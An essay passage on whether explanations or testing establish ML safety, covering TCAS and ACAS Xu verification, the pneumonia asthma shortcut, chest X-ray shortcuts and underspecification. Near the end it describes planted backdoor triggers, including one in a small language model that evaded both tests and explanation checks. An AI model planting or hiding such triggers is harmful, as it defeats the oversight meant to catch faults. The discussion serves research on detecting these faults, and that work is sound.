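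Eurocontrol then repeated the simulation with a proposed change to the reversal rules. This time TCAS reversed its instructions to both crews, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded. Engineers had developed this change before the accident, so they already knew about the weakness, but explaining a fault is of limited use if the repair takes years to reach aircraft. A similar conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001.

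The repair became part of TCAS version 7.1. In a 2009 evaluation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory described the version as correcting two potential safety problems. The first was in the reversal logic, which now recognises when two aircraft are chasing each other up or down with little vertical distance between them. The second was the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had answered by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 changed the instruction to "level off, level off". Europe required version 7.1 on existing airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

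Pilots' instructions had to change too. International guidance in 2002 let pilots use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but also described following controllers as the most important protection against collisions. The BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so is too dangerous. The organisation's procedures now require this.

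It might have helped the Tupolev's crew to know that a TCAS instruction to climb usually means the other aircraft is about to descend. The BFU noted that the crew had not taken this into account. None of them had trained with TCAS in a simulator, and the bureau recommended better training so that pilots would accept and trust the system. Supporters of dropping explanations could fairly point out that the crew mainly lacked a clear rule about whom to obey, which isn't an explanation. The Zurich controller had not known that the Boeing was descending, and this information would have been more useful to him than any explanation of the reasons. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

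### Rules computed by optimisation

Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they instead specify what the system should achieve and let a computer work out the rules. They build a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, then assign a cost to each bad outcome. A near-collision costs a great deal, while an unnecessary alert costs a little. Starting from the moment of closest approach and working backwards, the computer scores each possible instruction in each situation:

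score = immediate cost + expected score of the best next instruction.

The expectation averages over all the situations that might follow, weighted by their probability. The instruction with the lowest score is best, and the result is a large table that the aircraft's computer reads in flight.

Engineers can explain in general how they computed the table, and can compare the scores for any one situation. But nobody decided that a particular entry should be "climb", and the reasons for it involve a huge number of possible futures. If engineers dislike how the system behaves, they change the penalties or the model and recompute the table.

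The version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected calculations, whose settings come from training. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than three megabytes.

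Each network takes in five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. With about 13,000 adjustable numbers, it is tiny by current standards but still opaque. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters during earlier work on certification. Katz and colleagues argued that these tests could not rule out faults in the networks, because the measurements vary continuously and a network could give a wrong instruction for values between any two tested cases.

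### What a proof can establish

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check whether a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement for every input in a given range. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' method, searches for an input that violates the requirement. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete example of the fault. If it can show that none exists, the requirement holds throughout the range, including for inputs nobody tested.

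The search is difficult because of the units inside each network. A unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, but otherwise passes on zero:

output = max(0, sum).

Fixing which units pass on zero would reduce the network to linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex lets some units temporarily break the rule while it searches, and repairs them along the way. It considers a unit's two possibilities separately only when repairs keep failing. After doing this for about a tenth of the units, it could often settle the rest.

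Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, each on between one and 45 networks. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; the search ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; violated by 35 |
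| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked, in each of two versions |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | The search ran out of time on the one network checked |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked |

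The last violation was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The developers judged the 35 violations of the second requirement acceptable, however. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex could find the violations, but people had to judge whether they mattered, which required a general explanation of the networks' behaviour and an understanding of what the system was for.

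Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee the proofs, because Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, which could introduce errors. A more important limitation is that the requirements concern single instructions, while a drone avoids a collision by following a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to instructions and another aircraft flying straight ahead. The early prototype's networks still led to a collision in some cases, so the system could be unsafe even if all the earlier proofs were correct.

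Later methods have made verification more useful to engineers. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a way to correct a network that has failed a check, and mentions Marabou, a successor to Reluplex with a more efficient search. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. A proof needs a precise requirement, however, which is a problem for images. An engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances, but nobody can define "a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

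A proof can therefore replace an explanation when people want to know whether a system will ever do a specific thing under specific conditions, because it is better evidence of that than a plausible account of the system's reasoning. But people still have to choose which requirements to prove, and a system that provably meets them all can still have a fault that nobody thought to rule out.

Verification can also help produce explanations. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) looked at which units in an ACAS Xu network were active together and used these patterns to find new properties, each a range of inputs over which the network satisfies some requirement. Experts in collision avoidance confirmed that some of these properties made sense. Unlike most post hoc explanations, a proved property matches the model's behaviour within the stated range, although it may not explain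 why training produced that behaviour.

### One failure in a billion hours

For large airliners, regulators require that any failure that would be catastrophic have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that a new aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

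1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

No manufacturer can demonstrate this by flying. A thousand aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 250 years to accumulate a billion hours, and even a perfect record over that time would leave considerable doubt.

Engineers therefore combine testing with analysis of how the aircraft works. They list the ways in which each part can fail, estimate how often it does, and trace how failures could combine. Suppose a function has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

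1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

which is ten times better than the target. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures really are independent. A shared power supply could disable both channels at once, and so could the same software error. To rule this out, engineers need to understand the design. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

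Software does not wear out, so regulators do not normally accept an estimated failure rate for it. For the most critical programs, developers must instead trace every requirement to the code that implements it, have other people check the work, and show that their tests thoroughly exercise the program's logic. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers in a neural network, so a network would need other evidence.

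Regulators set less demanding targets for TCAS, because its failure leads to a collision only if other protections have already failed. But aviation's overall safety record is weak support for dropping explanations in general, because the people who certify an aircraft depend on a detailed account of its design, even though passengers can rely on the record without knowing how the aircraft works.

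### Explanations for developers, investigators and crews

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates *development and post-operational explainability* from *operational explainability*, based on who needs an explanation and when. Developers and certifying authorities need to understand how a model reaches its results to find errors and judge whether it will work beyond its training data. After an accident, investigators need enough recorded information to reconstruct what happened. For these groups, explanations support what EASA calls learning assurance, which partly replaces tracing requirements to code with a documented process for checking the data, the training and the finished model.

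Pilots and other users, by contrast, need explanations to decide what to do with an output and how far to trust it. EASA asks developers to work out which outputs need explaining and to consider the urgency of the situation in timing the explanations. A system that suggests a diversion because of bad weather might have several minutes to show its reasons, but a pilot who must start climbing within five seconds has no time to read an explanation.

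EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, to support the use of AI in aviation under the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that the proposal covers explainability, classifies systems by how much authority they have, and also considers safety impact in setting how much assurance they need. In slides about the proposal, EASA places users' interaction with AI under explainability, and over-reliance under human factors. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

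## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Engineers who verify a collision avoidance network can specify beforehand what a wrong instruction would be, but developers of medical models usually have only the records of past patients, whose outcomes depended partly on how doctors treated them. A pneumonia project at the University of Pittsburgh ran into this problem in the mid-1990s. Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, has often told the story since, including in the 2017 debate with LeCun, and it has become the usual example of an accurate model that was unsafe to use.

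### Hospital or home

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. A seriously ill patient may die at home, but a hospital is risky for someone with a weak immune system. Hospital care also cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The researchers wanted a model that could identify the patients who would be safe at home.

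Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 facts that a doctor might know at admission, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

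Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model was best. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same patients. With both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the rules were right for about 90% of the 4,352 test patients. But they rated 4,305 patients as low risk, and 422 of those had died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. To get there, Ambrosino and colleagues had to weight a death in that group 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The new rules rated 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 had died, but their overall accuracy was only 45%.

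The eight models performed similarly on a measure closer to what the clinicians wanted. When each predicted that a given share of patients would survive, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and any of the other models would typically require hundreds of thousands of patients.

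Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

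They also quote a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, from a second set of 2,287 patients that included some treated at home. That gap overstates the network's advantage. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues reported that logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases and then got worse with more, possibly because of how they had selected its variables. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, and the difference was not statistically significant.

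### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble with their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals would have admitted most of them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

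This explanation cannot be confirmed from the records, which do not show what treatment each patient received. The project's papers from the 1990s list asthma as a variable without mentioning the rule, so the account of how the rule was discovered relies on later recollection. But the pattern is well established, since Caruana and colleagues found it again when they reanalysed the same patients' data.

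Doctors who followed the predictions of a model with this pattern might have sent asthma patients home without the care that was keeping them alive. Nobody could inspect the neural network for the pattern, but the researchers assumed the network had learned it because the rule-based model had. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. But they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that the rule-based model had missed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home.

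The researchers decided to use only readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

### Why the test could not reveal the problem

The researchers had divided the patients at random into training and test sets, so both groups came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care. Suppose 200 test patients had asthma, and 10 of them died despite intensive care, but 40 would have died at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients would score better on this test than one that predicts 20%, even though a doctor considering sending them home needs the 20% figure. Correcting the model would therefore have lowered its test score, and adding more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that asthma patients had a low death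 rate under that care.

Asthma was a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Models that read medical images learn shortcuts too. This case is unusual because using the model would itself have caused the distribution shift, by changing the care that made its predictions true.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Their second set of patients reduced their reliance on this assumption but did not remove it. In that set, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) died, had a severe complication or needed intensive care. Doctors had actually sent home 280 patients, five of whom (1.8%) had such outcomes, so the network appeared to be at least as safe.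 But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. If hospital care prevented five serious outcomes among them, sending them home would have raised the network's rate to 10 in 394, or 2.5%.

### A model made of curves

For their 2015 reanalysis, Caruana and colleagues used a *generalised additive model* with pairwise terms. Such a model gives a patient points for each feature and adds them up:

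score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*(age and cancer) + …

Each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot and look at. In logistic regression it would have to be a straight line, but here it can bend or jump wherever the data do. A few terms depend on two features at once, which a reader can view as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had one curve for each of the 46 features and ten pairwise terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The total converts to a probability of death:

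probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

An average risk of one in ten corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and the patient's other features add nothing, the score is −0.85 and the risk of death is about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27 and the risk is about 19%. The curves provide a general explanation of the model, and a patient's points provide a local explanation of that patient's score. Neither explanation is post hoc, because the model calculates each score by adding the values on the curves to the baseline.

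The asthma pattern was visible at once, and so were others that the rules had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients get care earlier too. Risk jumped at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and it appeared to fall after 100, probably because so few patients were that old. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120.

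An expert can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model does not have the same effect, because the model may then learn part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana therefore advises keeping suspect features in the model, where people can see and edit them.

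However, an expert who edits the model cannot determine from the records how far to raise the risk, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. An expert with a mistaken theory could also remove a surprising pattern that was correct. Caruana and colleagues say that the lung disease and chest pain terms need further investigation before anyone changes them, and warn that the curves show correlations, not causes.

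The unedited model gave up hardly any accuracy. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a second task, predicting which of about 100,000 hospital patients would be back within 30 days. The AUC scores were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
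| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The second task shows that such models can be too large to read in full. That model had more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study 4,000 curves. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking only at those that matter most for a particular patient. This is sensible, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could easily rank low.

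### London's reply

London thinks the low risk scores were accurate and that people draw the wrong lesson from this case. Hospitals could have used the model to find patients for whom standard care was not enough. But they could not tell from the records which patients, with or without asthma, needed hospital care at all, because every patient's outcome reflected the treatment they had received. He recommends testing any medical model, including this one, on the exact decision it will support and using it only for that decision.

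Caruana agrees with much of this. He says the same model would suit an insurer that wanted to forecast costs, and that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for. Transparency about the data was also enough to reveal the general problem. Anyone who knew that the records covered only people in hospital could see, without an explanation of the model, that some patients rated low risk might not be safe at home. But that fact alone didn't show which patients those were. The asthma rule identified people with asthma as one such group.

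London also suggests that with full treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That would require enough asthma patients who didn't receive intensive care. If doctors sent nearly all of them there, the model would have few others for comparison, and those would probably be the mildest cases.

### Testing the real decision

The most direct test would be to send patients home or to hospital at random and count the deaths. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home. They proposed instead to randomise which doctors could consult the model, while leaving every doctor free to decide whom to admit.

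Researchers did run a trial much like this, using a readable score. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a points system, now known as the Pneumonia Severity Index, that sorts people into five risk classes. It was derived from the same 14,199 patients and does not use asthma as a factor. Researchers checked it on 38,039 other hospital patients and on the 2,287 from the second study. Canadian researchers then randomly assigned some hospitals to adopt a treatment plan that included the score. Chessman's summary of the trial, *A critical pathway reduced resource use without compromising safety and effectiveness*, reports that among 1,743 patients the plan saved resources without making care less safe.

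So London's demand was feasible, and an opaque model could have gone through the same kind of trial. But the trial probably wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem. Suppose about 870 patients had doctors who used the neural network, and 70 of those patients had asthma. If the doctors followed the network's advice and sent 30 more of the asthma patients home, and this raised those 30 patients' risk of death from 1% to 5%, there would be about one extra death, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The researchers would have needed a much larger trial or a plan to look at asthma patients separately.

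They might have made such a plan without seeing the rule, since the doctors already regarded asthma as dangerous. The researchers could also have checked the network more easily by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in the test records, adding one to each patient's count of diseases, and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. There were 46 features, so they could have tested every one this way and asked the doctors whether each change in predicted risk made sense. This check requires no access to the network's workings, so it weakens the case for insisting on readable models. But a list of how each feature changes the output is itself a rough general explanation of the network, so the check doesn't support doing without explanations.

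The staged argument allows for explanations at this point, before any patient has been exposed to the model. Here, the developers and the doctors advising them needed one. The argument has more trouble with its second premise, that testing establishes how a model fails. A large, well-run test accurately measured the network's performance on hospital patients but was misleading about the risk to asthma patients at home.

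### Rudin's case for readable models

Caruana's additive model is the kind of readable model that Rudin tells developers to build instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the opaque model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also thinks readable models usually exist, because many different models tend to fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. The eight pneumonia models had nearly identical error rates, which is consistent with her view. Her own example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate.

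Her proposed policy is fairly modest, since it would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs equally well. The rule gives up no accuracy, so London's complaint that a preference for simple models leads to deaths does not apply to it. She and London would disagree about cases in which the opaque model performs better, and about how hard developers should have to look for a readable alternative.

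Recent evidence on how often that happens is mixed. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 sets of tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the pneumonia records) and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in the same year, Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a large neural network they had trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, about the size of the pneumonia training set, it outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees, which had been among the strongest methods for such data. If additive models only match boosted trees, they may now be less accurate than TabPFN on tables of this size.

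Rudin's claim is also strongest for tables, where a doctor already understands what each column means. A curve for each pixel of an X-ray would explain very little, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

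## Chest X-ray models that failed at new hospitals

A model that reads X-rays has too many inputs for anyone to inspect one at a time, so developers have judged such models mainly by their test scores. Most of these scores come from *internal* tests, which use images held out from training but from the same hospitals as the training images. An *external* test uses images from other hospitals, so it also measures the effect of distribution shift. Two studies of chest X-ray models, from 2018 and 2021, found that external scores could be much lower and traced part of the difference to shortcuts.

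### A pneumonia detector that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives each model's AUC, which is how often the model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without.

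| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. If someone randomly draws one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, nearly three-quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH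 patient, which scored 0.861.

A network that the researchers trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps of the regions that pointed to NIH highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

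The researchers trained another network on Mount Sinai's images alone, and it distinguished images from the hospital's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

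Zech and colleagues also tested whether the pneumonia models relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, since the results above don't prove it. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients, against 0.1% at NIH), the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Concentrating the cases at NIH had a similar effect, with scores of 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana.

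The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the interval for the 0.732. Of the three original models, the one trained on data from both hospitals had the highest Indiana score, so its shortcut doesn't seem to have made it worse than the other two. But its Indiana score was still far below the AUC of 0.931 that a hospital might have expected.

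### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported many models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this type to find out what the models had learned.

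Many developers had taken images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other people from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this practice in their first dataset. It drew on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

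The models did well on held-out images from this dataset, but they lost half their predictive performance (presumably measured as AUC above 0.5) on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region, but these models also did much worse on the other dataset.

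The researchers checked several other possible reasons for the gap. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist, so it was not explained by any Spanish patients who had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs.

The researchers first looked for the shortcuts with *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by how much it influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm. They then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease does, but they also altered the markers and the image borders.

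Finally, the researchers tested the model on edited images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect when swapped. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

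This last step is the most convincing because it shows that the output depended on the marker, even if the saliency maps were not faithful to the model. The maps were mainly useful for choosing what to edit.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave says clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test (University of Washington Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

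### Newer imaging models

The 2025 paper *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. It presents software that screens large collections of X-rays before training and flags images for people to review.

Many developers still report mainly internal scores. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a 2026 review, covers 58 studies, of which only eight reported AUCs in a comparable form. The median internal AUC was 0.94. The review warns against using such figures to rank models, partly because some studies tested only internally and others externally. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, mention a model for knee scans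 whose AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 depending on the direction from which the scanner imaged the knee. This evidence is indirect, and repeating the hospital experiments with current models would be more informative.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

The shortcuts in the X-ray studies and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records raised the models' internal scores, so it is not surprising that the models learned them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a problem that can arise even when a shortcut does not raise the score. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Suppose that every training image with pneumonia shows both cloudy lungs and a certain marker, and that no other image shows either.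 A model will score the same whether it relies on the lungs, the marker or a mixture of the two. Nothing in the data favours the lungs, so what the model relies on may depend on chance during training.

One such accident is the *random seed*, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's initial settings. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models on the same data with the same design and changed only the seed. Within each group, the models scored almost identically on held-out data. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check particular kinds of behaviour. Some compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients. Others test the model on data from new conditions, such as a different instrument, or check whether its output changes when an image is altered in a way that should not matter.

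The models often performed differently from one another under these tests. For example, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease scored alike on familiar cameras but differed on a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers found similar effects in models for ordinary photographs, language and health records. Some models in a group deteriorated much less than others, and the usual test scores did not predict which. This suggests that the change in conditions was not the whole problem, since it alone should have affected all the models in a group about equally.

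For the staged argument, this means a good record applies only to one particular trained model. If a company retrains its model on the same data and gets the same test score, the new version may still behave differently at the next hospital. However, D'Amour and colleagues recommend more specific tests, not explanations. They also found that choosing models for good behaviour under stress need not reduce their ordinary accuracy. Supporters of relying on test results could accept all of this, provided somebody knows which stress tests to run.

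### A theorem about identical test results

How different can two models be if their test results are exactly the same? Shakhovska and colleagues proved a theorem about this in August 2026. Imagine two models that score X-rays and report pneumonia when the score is above zero. They assess the lungs in the same way, but Model B also adds a weight *W* = 8 if a certain marker is present:

- Model A: score = lung score
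- Model B: score = lung score + 8 × marker

The marker input is 1 if the marker is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. No image in the test data contains the marker, so Model B always adds 8 × 0 = 0. Then a new hospital starts using the model, and it prints this marker on its X-rays. For a patient whose lung score is −2, the results are:

| | Test data (marker = 0) | New hospital (marker = 1) |
|---|---|---|
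| Model A | −2, no pneumonia | −2, no pneumonia |
| Model B | −2, no pneumonia | 6, pneumonia |

If the scores convert to probabilities as they did in the pneumonia model made of curves, then at the new hospital Model A gives this patient a 12% chance of pneumonia and Model B gives 99.8%.

The two models give the same output for every patient in the test data, so any measure calculated from the inputs, outputs and correct answers will also be the same for both. Such measures include accuracy, AUC and calibration (whether, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease). Adding more test images will not distinguish the models if none of the images contains the marker.

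Shakhovska and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any drop in accuracy of less than 50 percentage points. They also built a pair with *W* = 8 on artificial data. The two models were indistinguishable in testing, but once the extra input became active, one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. A second theorem covers an input that is almost always zero, such as a marker that appears on only one image in 10,000. The two models' test results then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the input becomes rarer.

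The theorem proves that such pairs are possible but doesn't show that they are common, and Shakhovska and colleagues state that they do not claim models in use typically contain a hidden input of this kind. The theorem also covers only evidence from before the shift. Once X-rays with the marker arrive, Model B's outputs change, and a hospital that monitors its results could notice, though perhaps only after some patients had received a wrong diagnosis.

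They conclude that finding the fault beforehand requires access to the model's internals, for example to measure how strongly it responds to each input. This is true only if testers stick to data like the original test set. A tester who can run the model on new images could paste the marker onto an old X-ray and see the diagnosis change, without looking inside the model. If the model had only a dozen inputs, testers could try changing each one. An X-ray can contain far too many patterns for that, so testers would need some reason to suspect the marker.

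The marker could also be there on purpose. A *planted trigger*, or backdoor, is a feature that somebody has secretly trained a model to respond to. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that nobody can detect in practice by testing the model. For some kinds of model, even full access to the internals does not help, so explanations can't always make up for the limits of testing.

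Shakhovska and colleagues ran experiments with planted triggers that support the same conclusion. In one, a simple model predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. After the researchers planted a trigger, adding it to other messages fooled the model 88% of the time, up from 28%. The model's accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because that data also contained the trigger. A measure of how much the model's reasons had changed rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers withhold approval only when this measure exceeds 0.20, so the model would still have passed by that standard.

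They repeated the experiment with a small language model and checked its explanations on ordinary text. The trigger worked almost every time, but neither the test results nor the explanations revealed it. The explanations could not have revealed it, because none of the texts contained the trigger.

### Whether explanations reveal unknown faults

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be required before hospitals use such models. But they already suspected shortcuts when they made their saliency maps, because they knew how developers had collected the images. A developer without that suspicion would probably find it harder to detect shortcuts from the maps.

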